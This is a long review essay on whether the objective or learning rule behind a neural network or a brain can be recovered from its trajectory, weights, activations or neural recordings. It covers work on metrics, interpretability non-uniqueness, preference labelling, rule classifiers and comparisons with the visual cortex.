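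3. Build the matrix M = yyᵀ/(yᵀg) + uuᵀ, where u is at right angles to g. With more than two weights, add a similar term for each remaining direction. M turns g into y, because yᵀg cancels in the first term and uuᵀ has no effect on g.
4. Use M as the metric. Natural gradient descent then gives back g, the step the system took.

With u = (1, −1), M has the rows (2, −1) and (−1, 1). The off-diagonal entries represent the cross-talk, and the same M works at every point on the path. The path rules out objectives that got worse along it, such as keeping both synapses strong. A temporary setback doesn't rule out an objective, because Shoji and colleagues can apply the recipe to that objective's average over a window of time.

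One could prefer the candidates that need the least distorted metric. At an angle of 45 degrees, the least distorted M stretches one direction 5.8 times as much as another, and at 80 degrees about 130 times as much. But this preference will mislead if the real learning rule is far from ordinary gradient descent. Feedback alignment, a proposed brain-like alternative to backpropagation, sends errors back through fixed random connections. Shoji and colleagues used it to train a small network to recognise handwritten digits. The loss fell on average, and they could calculate a metric for the learning rule, but it differed from the ordinary one.

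Surace and colleagues explain that once the metric is fixed, it converts each step into a slope, and that an objective can account for the steps under that metric only if the slopes fit together into a single landscape, so that a walk around any closed loop ends at the height where it began. If they fit, the objective is unique up to a constant.

This check needs steps from many starting points. For example, if the second synapse started at 0.5 instead of 1, it would fall to 0.45 with independent synapses and to 0.4 with cross-talk. An experimenter who assumed the ordinary metric would find that the steps with cross-talk fit no objective. But without an assumed metric, even steps from every possible starting point do not determine the objective. If the first synapse's term in the objective counted ten times as much and that synapse changed at a tenth of the rate, every step would be the same.

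A metric for a thousand synapses has 500,500 separate entries, each of which may vary with the synapses' strengths. Surace and colleagues suggest narrowing the choice with biological principles, such as counting two changes as equal if they take the cell the same amount of energy. They also discuss a model of how a synapse adjusts its probability of releasing transmitter and the size of its response. The available data fit the ordinary metric but are probably too few to rule out one based on energy use.

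In *Synaptic Weight Distributions Depend on the Geometry of Plasticity* (2023), Pogodin, Cornford and colleagues propose a way to measure the metric. In their theory, learning converts each weight to another scale, takes an ordinary downhill step there, and converts the result back. On a logarithmic scale, for example, each step multiplies the weight instead of adding to it. They prove that in a large network with weakly correlated inputs and small weight changes, the total changes follow a bell curve on the correct scale, for any data and a broad class of losses. An experimenter who doesn't know the objective could therefore measure synapses before and after learning and look for the scale on which the changes form a bell curve.

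Neuroscientists have found that the logarithms of synaptic strengths roughly follow a bell curve in several brain areas. Pogodin and colleagues take this as evidence against the ordinary metric. However, the researchers who tracked such strengths over time in rodents weren't training the animals on a task. The theorem also assumes that each synapse has its own scale and doesn't influence its neighbours, so the method couldn't detect the cross-talk in the example.

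### How many explanations fit one network

Recordings of hidden units can determine a finished network's weights from surprisingly few inputs. Sarangi, Sverdlov and colleagues (2026) study how many are needed in *Finite Probes Suffice*. For a network with three layers of 100 units, their theorem for outputs alone requires 60,601 inputs to determine the function the network computes. If one can also record the hidden units, 101 inputs are enough to determine almost any setting of the weights. These results require units with a smooth response. With the common ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input, no finite number of inputs determines the function exactly.

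Knowing every weight in a network doesn't settle what algorithm it runs. This matters for learned goals because a network has a mesa-objective, as Hubinger and colleagues define it, only if it performs an internal search. If two accounts of the algorithm fit equally well and only one includes a search, it is unclear whether the network has a mesa-objective.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the explanations that fit networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network can compute XOR by checking that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or by checking for each of the two input combinations that give 1. The researchers wanted to know which algorithm of this kind the network used, and where in the network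 it was carried out.

They first looked for circuits, parts of the network that still compute XOR when everything else is removed, and found 85. For each circuit, they then listed the ways to interpret its neurons as logic gates that were consistent with the neurons' activations. They found an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total. They didn't require circuits to be minimal, so some of the 85 may differ only by an extra connection that doesn't affect the output.

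Starting from the algorithm didn't give a unique answer either. Méloux and colleagues took two algorithms for XOR and searched for neurons that could stand for the intermediate steps. To test a match, they replaced the neurons' activations with those from another input and checked whether the output changed as it would in the algorithm. They found 159 different matches that passed perfectly, including some for each algorithm.

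As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the analysis started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from algorithms. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates. No network had exactly one interpretation of its circuits, and fewer than 2% had exactly one match with an algorithm.

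Méloux and colleagues consider several replies. One is that an explanation doesn't need to be unique if it lets people predict and control the network. That seems reasonable for many engineering purposes, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know which goal, if any, the network represents. Another is to prefer the simplest explanation, but this didn't single one out in their experiments, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to dismiss a completely different account. They also note that physicists accept two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different things and make the same predictions.

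They see more promise in stricter tests based on causal abstraction. These tests require interventions on the network to match interventions on the algorithm and, in their full form, must account for every state of the network. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows that such tests aren't enough by themselves. They need a map from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables, and if that map can be arbitrarily complicated, any network matches any algorithm under mild assumptions. Sutter, Minder and colleagues found perfect matches between language models with random weights and an algorithm for working out which person in a sentence receives something, a task those models can't do.

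The free map causes the problem here, as the free metric does for learning trajectories. Restricting the map, for instance to linear maps, removes the problem but assumes something about how networks store information, and there is evidence that they don't store everything linearly. Sutter and colleagues also found that simpler maps were enough for a perfect match as training progressed, so the map's complexity is somewhat informative. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) also points out that causal abstraction gives a yes-or-no result, which makes it awkward to apply to explanations that are only partly right.

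Large networks trained on rich data may also have fewer explanations than toy ones. Méloux and colleagues trained a bigger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and still found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) tested three small language models on questions such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. Yavuz picked 12 neurons for each question and overwrote their activations with those from a simpler question, such as who the main character is. In 28 of 32 cases, the model then ranked the answer to the simpler question above the original answer, in this example Simba above Scar.

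Yavuz tried all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons and found that in 17 of those 28 cases, two groups with no neuron in common were each enough. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model's confidence in its answer was lower and in only 4 of the other 13, though Yavuz chose the confidence cutoff after seeing some of the results. The two groups may be backups for each other within one algorithm, so this is a milder form of non-uniqueness than Méloux and colleagues found.

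### Which part holds the preferences

Even if everyone agrees on how the mechanism works, someone still has to say which part of it is the goal. *Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) distinguishes three levels of access. *Black-box* access shows what the agent does with any input. *White-box* access also shows the agent's algorithm, but without meaningful labels, like code in which random strings have replaced all the names. *Structured white-box* access adds the labels, which show which modules hold beliefs, hold preferences and select actions.

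Armstrong argues that white-box access doesn't show which parts of a system to label as beliefs, preferences, or the action selector, and that favoring simpler descriptions doesn't either. If beliefs and preferences both feed into the choice of action, their labels can be swapped without changing the diagram. Both can also be treated as mere connections, with everything else labeled the action selector. That description is simpler than the sensible one because it doesn't have to specify the boundaries between modules. It is essentially the planner that ignores its reward, from Armstrong's earlier paper with Mindermann.

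The two-state agent supports the claim. Under the shaped reward, its memory holds four numbers, and its code picks the action with the higher number. The reward for staying in B is −1 if the numbers are long-run values, but −2 if they are the immediate rewards of an agent that ignores the future. One could even call the numbers losses and say the agent seeks the greatest loss. A commenter on Armstrong's post suggests that preferences may be something an onlooker computes from many of the agent's parameters, rather than a part of the agent. That is the case here, since the agent's memory does not contain the reward of −1.

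Armstrong's remedy is to add assumptions about preferences, for example that they change more slowly than beliefs. How much this helps depends on the agent. Suppose an agent plans using two tables, one of where each action leads and another of the reward for each step. If an experimenter changes where the actions lead and lets the agent explore, only the first table should change, so the experimenter could tell which table holds beliefs and which holds preferences. In an agent that stores only action values, the same numbers change whether the experimenter alters the world or the reward, so the test can't separate beliefs from preferences.

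Silencing a part and seeing whether behaviour changes doesn't show what the part does either. In another experiment, Yavuz set 12 neurons of a small language model to zero while it answered questions about capital cities. The correct answer's lead over the alternative fell by 27%, while silencing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. But the first 12 neurons don't seem to store the answer. They were about equally active whatever the question, so replacing their activations with those from questions about other capitals changed almost nothing.

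Another commenter on Armstrong's post argues that simplicity should help after all. For example, when two hockey teams switch ends, a description that separates what each team wants from how it plays is much easier to update. Armstrong replies that the division of an algorithm that gives the simplest description probably won't be the one that best separates preferences from everything else. He thinks researchers should study empirically how easy it is to pick out preferences.

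## Simulations in which the right answer is known

Engineers know how they trained an artificial network, so they can test how well its training method can be identified from recordings of its activity. They train many networks with different methods, record their activity, and train a classifier to identify the method behind each recording. Shoji and colleagues showed that almost any objective fits a learning trajectory if one can choose the metric freely. A classifier avoids this problem because it only has to choose from a short list of methods, but it cannot identify a method that is not on the list.

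### Four learning rules and 1,056 networks

Nayebi and colleagues trained networks with four learning rules and tested whether a classifier could tell the rules apart. Two of the rules, stochastic gradient descent with momentum (SGDM) and Adam, are standard forms of backpropagation. SGDM combines the slope of the error on the current batch of examples with the slopes from earlier batches. Adam does the same and also adjusts the step size separately for each weight.

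The other two rules respond to an objection to backpropagation as a theory of the brain. Backpropagation sends errors backwards through connections that exactly mirror the forward ones, but there is little biological evidence for such mirroring, according to an account of the work published by the Stanford AI Lab. Feedback alignment, which Shoji and colleagues also used, keeps the backward connections random and fixed. Information alignment adjusts them during learning, partly by a Hebbian mechanism.

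Each network learned one of four tasks. Three used labels: sorting photographs into 1,000 categories (ImageNet), sorting sound recordings into 794 categories, and sorting small images into ten categories (CIFAR-10). The fourth, SimCLR, used the ImageNet photographs without their labels and trained a network to respond similarly to two altered copies of the same photograph and differently to different photographs. Nayebi and colleagues used four shallower architectures for CIFAR-10 and six architectures for each of the other tasks, which makes 22 pairings of task and architecture. They trained every pairing with each of the four rules and 12 combinations of batch size and random seed, for a total of 1,056 runs.

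At 21 points during training, the researchers took three measurements from each layer, each corresponding to something a neuroscientist might measure. Weights stood in for synaptic strengths and activations for firing rates. The third measurement was how much a layer's output changes when its input changes slightly, which resembles stimulating one neuron and recording from another.

Nayebi and colleagues gave the classifiers summary statistics for each layer instead of its raw values. These included the mean, median, variance and overall size of the values, and the same statistics for their absolute values and squares. They discarded any statistic that diverged during training, which left 24. Each example given to a classifier contained one layer's statistics over the course of the network's training and whether the layer was early, middle or deep in the network.

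They tried a linear classifier, a small neural network and a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees. The table shows how often each one identified the correct rule on examples held back for testing. Guessing would be correct 25% of the time.

| Actual rule | Linear classifier | Small neural network | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 41.9% | 58.2% | 99.5% |
| SGDM | 48.5% | 50.8% | 99.8% |
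| Information alignment | 77.3% | 63.1% | 99.4% |
| Feedback alignment | 53.0% | 71.3% | 99.9% |

The small neural network labelled Adam as SGDM 21% of the time and SGDM as Adam 26% of the time. It mixed up the two alignment rules about half as often. Adam and SGDM differ mainly in the size of their steps, and Nayebi and colleagues infer that step size is harder to detect than the direction in which a rule moves the weights. A reviewer of their paper objected that telling Adam from SGDM means recognising a learning rate, which is a different problem from recognising a learning rule.

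The random forest's near-perfect scores come from a fairly easy test. Nayebi and colleagues split the examples at random, so for almost any test example, the forest had trained on a nearly identical one that differed only in batch size or random seed. They therefore also held back all the networks with a given architecture, and the forest did not do much worse on these. It also still performed reasonably well when they held back one combination of batch size and data order at a time, though it had trained on each of the two in other combinations. These results held when the forest was given only the weights or only the activations, but less consistently when it was given only the third measurement.

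A classifier might also be detecting performance rather than the learning rule, since some rules train better networks than others. But SGDM and information alignment reach similar accuracy on ImageNet with the ResNet architectures, and classifiers could still separate them easily with any of the three measurements. The same reviewer wanted a stricter test, in which the networks have exactly the same accuracy when measured.

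### Noise, few neurons and gaps in the record

Neuroscientists can't record every neuron, and their recordings are noisy. To see how much this matters, Nayebi and colleagues added random noise to the measurements and kept only some of the units. They tested one architecture, ResNet-18, and one task, telling feedback alignment from information alignment, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. They estimate that the smallest share of units they kept, 0.003%, corresponds to what electrodes can record from the visual cortex.

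| Measurement | All units, no noise | 0.003% of units, no noise | 0.003% of units, most noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 89% | 74% | 52% |
| Activations | 86% | 84% | 82% |
| Change in output with input | 95% | 44% | 48% |

The measurement that was most informative under perfect conditions was useless when only a few units were measured, while activations remained almost as informative. This helps neuroscientists, who can record firing much more easily than synaptic strengths.

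The random forest also needed far fewer checkpoints to match its accuracy on the full series when they were 25 passes through the training data apart instead of five. When trained only on the first third of the series, the forest did worse on the later thirds, and the linear classifier often did no better than chance. Nayebi and colleagues recommend recording several hundred neurons at wide intervals throughout learning. One reviewer thought it was a stretch to conclude that this would be enough in a real brain, because the four rules and the architectures may not be representative.

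### A rule without an objective

The random forest classifies the learning rule without being given the objective, and it doesn't identify the objective. But the objective may affect the same statistics. When Nayebi and colleagues held back a whole task, accuracy was lowest when the forest had trained on labelled tasks and was tested on SimCLR, and when it had trained on deep networks and was tested on the shallow CIFAR-10 networks. The SimCLR networks had the same architectures and were trained on the same photographs as the ImageNet ones, so the lower accuracy on SimCLR suggests that a rule affects these statistics somewhat differently under a different objective.

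A reviewer asked whether a classifier could tell supervised from unsupervised training. The data that Nayebi and colleagues have made public would suit such a test, since they include 288 networks trained on ImageNet with labels and 288 trained with SimCLR. Even a perfect score would need careful interpretation, because SimCLR alters the photographs in its own way, and a classifier might detect the effect of the altered images instead of the objective.

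A bigger obstacle for brains is that the forest learned from more than 15,000 examples labelled with the correct rule, and no such labels exist for brains. One could train the forest on artificial networks and then apply it to neurons, but it could only output one of its four rules, even if the brain used a fifth. The four don't include a purely Hebbian rule, because deep networks easily fail to train with one. The networks also started from random weights, whereas evolution has already shaped an animal's brain before birth. An adult animal has also already learned to recognise natural scenes, so an experimenter would have to find a task that was new to it.

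Another approach fits the learning rule itself instead of choosing one from a list. *Flexible inference of learning rules from de novo learning data* (2025) uses a neural network to represent how each trial changes a learner's decisions and checks the method on simulated learners with known rules before applying it to animals.

### Two tasks that a probe could not separate

Although a classifier can recognise a learning rule well, probes failed to recognise a network's task in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025). Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 linear networks, each on one of two tasks. Both tasks involved separating two clouds of points, but the clouds' centres and spreads differed between the tasks. They then used linear and non-linear probes to predict each network's task from its raw weights. Both kinds of probe performed at chance once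 there were enough networks for a reliable result.

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goals are not directly encoded in a network, because so many different weight settings can achieve the same goal. They acknowledge that the probes might be inadequate, but think this less likely because both kinds failed.

However, both kinds took raw weights as input, and raw weights are awkward to work with. Take a linear network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two hidden units, h₁ and h₂. Its task is to output x₁, so all the weights from x₂ are zero. The table gives the other weights for three versions of the network.

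| Version | x₁ to h₁ | x₁ to h₂ | h₁ to output | h₂ to output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Hidden units swapped | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Signs flipped around h₁ | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

All three versions output x₁, yet the weight from x₁ to h₁ is 1, 0 or −1. If the random starting weights are as likely to be positive as negative, training produces the original and the flipped version equally often. Each of these weights then averages zero across networks, as it would if the networks had learned to output x₂. A linear probe, which multiplies each weight by a fixed number and adds up the results, can therefore hardly distinguish networks that output x₁ from those that output x₂.

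The task is still easy to read from the weights by multiplying those along each path from an input to the output and adding up the products for that input. The sum is 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂ in every version. A non-linear probe could learn this calculation, but it would have to do so from at most 1,000 networks whose weights also depend on their random starting values.

An even simpler way to tell Rajcic and Søgaard's networks apart is to run each one on points from both tasks and see where it does well. This works unless the same boundary happens to solve both tasks, in which case the networks might really be indistinguishable. Anyone with the weights can run the network, so the information was available to the probes in some form. The experiment is therefore evidence that raw weights are a poor input for a generic probe. It is not good evidence that goals leave no trace, and certainly not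 that most pairs of goals are indistinguishable, as Rajcic and Søgaard suggest.

The statistics that Nayebi and colleagues used don't have this problem. The median of a layer's weights doesn't depend on the order of the units, and flipping signs doesn't change squares or absolute values. This may be part of why their classifiers succeeded, although the researchers also had data from the whole course of training and were asking a different question.

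### Reading a network from its responses

Researchers in weight-space learning build models that take other networks as input, and much of their effort goes into handling reordered units. Some design the model so that reordering can't affect its output. Others record how the network responds to chosen inputs instead of using its weights. Sarangi and colleagues compared these approaches on networks that had each learned to reproduce a single picture, which the model had to classify.

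This is close to the problem on which Rajcic and Søgaard's probes failed. Each network learned to reproduce a different picture. For pictures of handwritten digits, a method that uses the weights and allows for reordering, rescaling and flipped signs identified the correct digit 96.6% of the time. A method that uses only the network's outputs reached 98.4%, and one that also records every hidden layer, which Sarangi and colleagues call HiddenProbe, reached 98.6%. Guessing would give about 10%. For the more varied pictures of CIFAR-10, the three methods scored 38.8%, 57.0% and 58.0%, respectively.

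Hidden units added little here, probably because the picture is the network's output. They helped more in predicting how accurately a network classifies images it was not trained on. For networks trained on photographs of house numbers, the rank correlation between predicted and actual accuracy was 0.957 with hidden layers and 0.873 without. When architectures varied, both response-based methods did better than methods that used the weights. This matters for applying a classifier to systems built differently from its training examples.

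A network with ReLU units can't be identified exactly from a finite number of inputs. But Sarangi and colleagues prove that if two such networks agree on enough randomly chosen inputs, they are probably close to each other on average. The proof requires fewer inputs if the hidden units are recorded too.

These methods recover what a network computes and, in the picture experiment, something about its training target. None of them was tested on identifying a loss or a reward. They also could not distinguish two objectives that lead to the same finished network, such as squared and absolute error in the one-weight example.

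### Sparse and dense rewards

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, trained classifiers to recognise whether a policy was trained on a sparse or a dense reward. A sparse reward is close to zero in nearly all states, while a dense one gives points almost everywhere. An agent with a sparse reward has to look far ahead to earn anything, so Xu and Rivera treat a resemblance to such agents as a sign of goal-directedness. They score each policy as p/(1 − p), where p is the classifier's probability that the policy came from a sparse reward, so a policy with p = 0.8 scores 4.

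The first simulations used 10,000 random worlds, each with ten states and four actions. The classifiers could distinguish policies that were optimal for some reward from random policies, mainly by whether the policy stayed in one state forever. They could not distinguish policies for sparse rewards from policies for dense ones.

The second experiment used Taxi, a simple game with 500 states in which a taxi collects and delivers a passenger. Xu and Rivera trained 50 agents with random rewards in 1% of the states and 50 with random rewards in all of them. A graph neural network learned to separate the two groups well, but its input was only the action each agent would take in each state, which is behaviour, not internal activity. Xu and Rivera left out the agents' stored action values because these were much smaller under sparse rewards, and a classifier might have relied on their size alone.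 That difference in size would be a good clue for someone who only wants to know the training reward.

In a further test, Xu and Rivera changed 70 to 80 of an agent's actions so that the taxi got stuck in loops. This should have made the agent look much less goal-directed, but the classifier's score hardly changed. They concluded that the classifier was measuring something else, perhaps how often the taxi stays where it is.

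To test language models, the researchers fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B, a model from Meta, on mathematical word problems. In the dense version, every token (a word or part of a word) counted towards the loss, and in the sparse version only one or ten randomly chosen tokens per text did. This time the classifier read internal activations. After training on models fine-tuned on one set of problems, it recognised densely trained models fine-tuned on another set with over 70% accuracy, where chance is 50%. It also placed the ten-token models between the one-token and the dense ones.

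The two versions probably don't differ in objective. Averaged over the random choice, the loss on one token equals the mean loss on all of them, so both versions push the model in the same direction on average, though the sparse version does so with much more noise. The classifier may have detected that noise, or how far fine-tuning had moved the model. Xu and Rivera warn that the classifier might be overfitting to quirks of the fine-tuning process, and they tested only one base model.

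### Imitation or reward

*Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the two usual ways developers adapt a trained language model. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers and learns from the rewards they receive. Whether one can tell afterwards which method a developer used depends on where one looks for evidence.

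*Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models* (2025) compared weights before and after training and found two regular changes in their structure. Both appeared after supervised fine-tuning and after reinforcement learning, so neither would distinguish the two methods.

Activity inside the model looks more promising. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry* (2025) estimated how much each internal connection contributes to a model's answers, before and after reinforcement learning. Activity was generally stronger and more varied afterwards. The changes were much weaker or inconsistent after direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers without generating any of its own. These results compare groups of models, each measured against its own version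 before fine-tuning. Classifying a single model of unknown origin would require the differences to be large compared with the normal variation between models, and the earlier version might not be available for comparison.

Xu and Rivera's classifier labelled a model trained with DPO as sparse about 66% of the time, which they took as tentative evidence that the classifier generalises to other kinds of sparse training. But if DPO changes a model relatively little, a classifier that measures the amount of change could also produce this result.

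Identifying the training method would not identify the objective, because a developer can use either method to teach a model almost anything. The subject of the training may be easier to recover. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares a model's activations on the first few tokens of unrelated text before and after fine-tuning. An AI agent then uses the differences to infer what the fine-tuning was for.

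## Comparing trained networks with the visual system

Neuroscientists compare the brain with artificial networks whose objectives they know, because they have no brains with known objectives on which to train a classifier. If a network trained on one objective responds to pictures much as an animal's neurons do, and networks trained on other objectives don't, that is some evidence that a similar objective shaped the animal's visual system. But many different networks predict the same neurons' responses about equally well.

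### From a good fit to an objective

Signals from the eye pass through several areas of the primate cortex that help the animal recognise objects. The first is V1, followed by V2, V4 and the inferior temporal cortex (IT). A typical comparison with one of these areas has five steps:

1. Choose a candidate objective, such as sorting photographs into 1,000 categories, and train a network on it.
2. Show the same images to the network and to an animal, and record the activations in each layer and the firing of neurons in the area.
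3. For each neuron, use some of the images to fit a weighted sum of one layer's activations to the neuron's responses.
4. Use the weighted sum to predict the neuron's responses to the remaining images, and correlate the predictions with the recordings. The median correlation over all neurons is the network's *neural predictivity*. Researchers usually report the best layer.
5. Repeat this for other networks, and credit the brain with the objective of the best scorer.

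Yamins, Hong and colleagues used this approach in *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex* (2014), and many others have used it since. A public benchmark called Brain-Score now ranks networks by how well they predict a shared set of recordings.

The third step is necessary because nobody knows in advance which unit corresponds to which neuron. *Beyond linear regression* (Ivanova, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2022) explains why most researchers allow only a weighted sum in this step. A more powerful function could itself compute a late layer's features from an early layer's, and the two layers would then score the same. With a weighted sum, a good fit means that the network and the brain represent images in similar ways, up to a linear transformation. The paper describes how researchers go on to infer from this that similar optimisation constraints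 shaped both.

Even a weighted sum can hide differences between networks. Suppose images vary in two features, x and y, and one network has units x and y while another has units x and 10y. If a neuron's response is 3x + y, both networks fit it perfectly, with weights of 3 and 1 for the first and 3 and 0.1 for the second. The same is true of any neuron whose response is a weighted sum of x and y, so these fits can't distinguish the two networks, or the objectives that produced them, even though the second network is far more sensitive to y.

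*Representational similarity analysis* (RSA) involves no fitting. Mehta and Bonner (2026) describe the usual version in *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models*. For every pair of images, researchers calculate how different the network's two activation patterns are, as 1 minus their correlation, and do the same for the brain. The score is the rank correlation between the two lists of differences. If a network's differences are 0.2 for dog and cat, 0.8 for cat and car, and 0.9 for dog and car, and the brain's are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, the score is 1, the maximum, because both lists rank the pairs in the same order. RSA can detect some differences that regression misses, such as the extra weight on y in the second network.

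Neither score is enough to determine why a network fits. The fit could be due to the objective, the architecture, the training images, the test images or the scoring method. The fifth step is justified only if one can rule out every explanation except the objective.

### Different training, similar scores

The learning rule seems to have little effect on how well a trained network predicts neural responses, as long as the network learns its task. In *Two Routes to Scalable Credit Assignment without Weight Symmetry* (2020), Kunin, Nayebi and colleagues trained one architecture, ResNet-18, to classify ImageNet photographs with backpropagation and with several rules that don't need the backward connections to mirror the forward ones. They then used the networks to predict recordings from V4 and IT in macaques. Networks trained with any of the reasonably effective rules predicted the recordings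 about as well as the network trained with backpropagation. The exception was feedback alignment, which learned the task very poorly. Kunin and colleagues suggest that the responses of a brain that has already learned may depend little on the rule it learned with.

The result is less of a problem for identifying objectives, because all these rules reduced the same classification error. If the choice of rule makes no difference, it can't be confused with the objective.

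To isolate the effect of the objective, researchers need to compare networks that share an architecture and training images. Colin Conwell and colleagues made large-scale comparisons with such controls. *Modeling Visual Cortex by Maximizing Layer-wise Multiscale Manifold Capacity* (Yerxa, Chung and Simoncelli, 2026) cites their work for the observation that networks with the same architecture and training images tend to predict the cortex about equally well. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (Mahner, Lam and colleagues, 2026) cites it among studies in which training data and objective often mattered more than architecture. Both points can be true if the objective has a small effect and the architecture has an even smaller one.

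Mehta and Bonner changed only the labels. They started with a pretrained network, such as CLIP, which learned to match images with captions, and found the direction in which its responses to the ImageNet photographs varied most. Splitting the photographs at the median along this direction gave two classes, and splitting them along the next two directions as well gave eight. They then trained networks from scratch to predict only these classes. A label with eight possible values carries at most 3 bits of information, compared with about 10 for the usual 1,000 categories.

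In RSA comparisons, networks trained on as few as eight classes were at least as similar to macaque IT and the human ventral stream (the pathway from V1 to the temporal lobe) as the 1,000-category network was. Regression gave similar results. A researcher who followed the fifth step would therefore have no good reason to conclude that the brain learned fine distinctions, and might conclude that it learned eight broad ones.

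The comparison did rule out classes derived from raw pixels, which mostly sort photographs by features such as brightness and contrast. Networks that Mehta and Bonner trained on these classes scored below an untrained one. The objective is partially identifiable here, since we can tell from the recordings that meaningful categories fit better than pixel statistics, but not how many categories there are. Mehta and Bonner found similar trends with hand-made labels and with broad categories from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words in a hierarchy, so the coarse labels probably didn't work only because CLIP had already learned fine ones.

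Networks with similar neural scores still differed in their internal activity and in how well they matched people's judgements of similarity. In a network trained on four coarse classes, the classes occupy separate regions of the activation space, whereas they overlap in the network that supplied the labels. In a large dataset where participants picked the odd one out of three pictures, networks trained on coarse classes agreed with people considerably better than the 1,000-category network did, and better than every other network that Mehta and Bonner tested, including CLIP.

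The neural scores may be close because networks share the features that predict neurons best. Mahner and colleagues broke down the responses of 162 vision networks to 22,248 pictures of objects into 50 dimensions for each network. Each dimension groups certain pictures, such as those of animals or those with a similar texture. They then measured how consistently each dimension reappeared in the other networks.

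Networks with more of these shared dimensions predicted IT more accurately, with a correlation of 0.74. Within each network, the more widely shared half of the dimensions predicted IT better than the other half. Mahner and colleagues found that no single factor, whether architecture, objective or training data, explained which networks had more shared dimensions. If the dimensions that best predict IT appear in networks trained on many different objectives, a good fit to IT mostly reflects what those objectives have in common.

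The objective did have some effect, though. In 23 networks with the same architecture and training images, those trained to recognise objects or scenes had more shared dimensions than those trained on geometric tasks or simple image processing, although all 23 had few compared with the full set. Some of the other comparisons involved only nine or ten networks, so they could easily have missed a moderate effect of the objective.

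### When an untrained network wins

An untrained network has an architecture but no training objective, so it can serve as a control for the effect of training. Training improves the match to early visual areas only a little, if at all. Mehta and Bonner found that an untrained network matched macaque V1 better than any of their trained ones, and that training made little difference in the early visual areas of humans. Yerxa and colleagues found that training a network to classify photographs improved its predictions of V1 neurons only modestly, and that hand-designed filters predicted those neurons much better than any of the networks they trained.

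*Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (Leutenegger, 2026) compared an untrained network with four networks that were each trained with a different learning rule: backpropagation, feedback alignment, predictive coding, or spike-timing-dependent plasticity (STDP). Predictive coding reduces a network's errors in predicting its own activity. STDP changes the connection between two neurons according to which fires first. All five networks were small and had the same architecture, and the training set was 8,000 CIFAR-10 images. The brain data were fMRI scans of three people who looked at 720 pictures of objects. The table gives RSA scores for V1, for an object-selective area called LOC, and for IT.

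| Network | CIFAR-10 accuracy | V1 | LOC | IT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 75.0% | 0.022 | 0.008 | 0.009 |
| STDP | 57.4% | 0.027 | 0.004 | 0.009 |
| Predictive coding | 56.7% | 0.012 | 0.004 | 0.008 |
| Feedback alignment | 38.8% | 0.009 | 0.004 | 0.008 |
| Untrained | 10.0% | 0.053 | −0.003 | 0.004 |

The four trained networks did not differ significantly from one another in LOC, and neither did all five networks in IT. The comparison concerns objectives as well as learning rules, because STDP trained the layers compared with V1 and LOC without using the image labels. But the scans were so noisy that one person's data predicted the others' with a score of only about 0.02 in LOC and IT. The lack of significant differences there is therefore weak evidence that the networks are equally good.

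*Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1* (Leutenegger, 2026) reported in November that the untrained network's lead in V1 depended on image size and on how the brain data were prepared. The lead vanished when the pictures were 32 pixels across, the size the networks were trained on, instead of 224. Leutenegger therefore revised the conclusion that architecture matters more than learning, which the lead had seemed to support strongly.

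An fMRI scanner measures activity in small blocks of tissue called voxels. Each voxel has an average response, and the profile of these averages is present in the response to every picture. Leaving this profile in the data makes any two pictures that both drive V1 strongly count as similar, whatever they show. The score then depends largely on how strongly each picture drives V1, which depends on the picture's contrast. Subtracting the profile reduced the untrained network's lead from 0.030 to 0.005. Leutenegger then predicted that leaving the profile in would create a lead for the untrained network in a second dataset, and it did in all eight people scanned.

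Of 28 versions of the RSA on the first dataset, 5 showed the untrained network to be clearly more like V1 than the backpropagation network, 9 showed it to be clearly less like V1, and 14 were inconclusive. Regression showed the backpropagation network to be more like V1 in both datasets. So whether training appears to make a network more like V1 could depend on which standard analysis is used.

The regression scores raise a further problem for the fifth step. Leutenegger also predicted the voxels from two numbers per picture, its average brightness and its local contrast. On the first dataset this scored 0.081, compared with 0.064 for the backpropagation network when its activations were also averaged over the whole picture. Brightness and contrast have no training objective, so the best score here gives no objective to attribute to the brain. These networks were very small, and larger ones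 might do better.

### A known network in the brain's place

When networks score almost the same, they may all be equally good models of the brain, or the scores may not separate good models from bad ones. Nobody knows which model of the brain is correct, so Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023), in *System Identification of Neural Systems*, replaced the brain with a known artificial network and tested whether the standard methods would identify it.

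The experiment used six architectures, all trained on ImageNet. AlexNet, VGG11 and ResNet18 are convolutional networks, in which each unit takes input from a small patch of the layer below. CORnet-S combines convolution with recurrent connections, which feed activity back into the network. ViT-B/32 is a transformer, which can combine information from distant parts of an image, and MLP-Mixer alternates between mixing information across patches and within them. Each network served as the target in turn, with all six as candidates. The candidate with the same architecture as the target usually started from different random weights.

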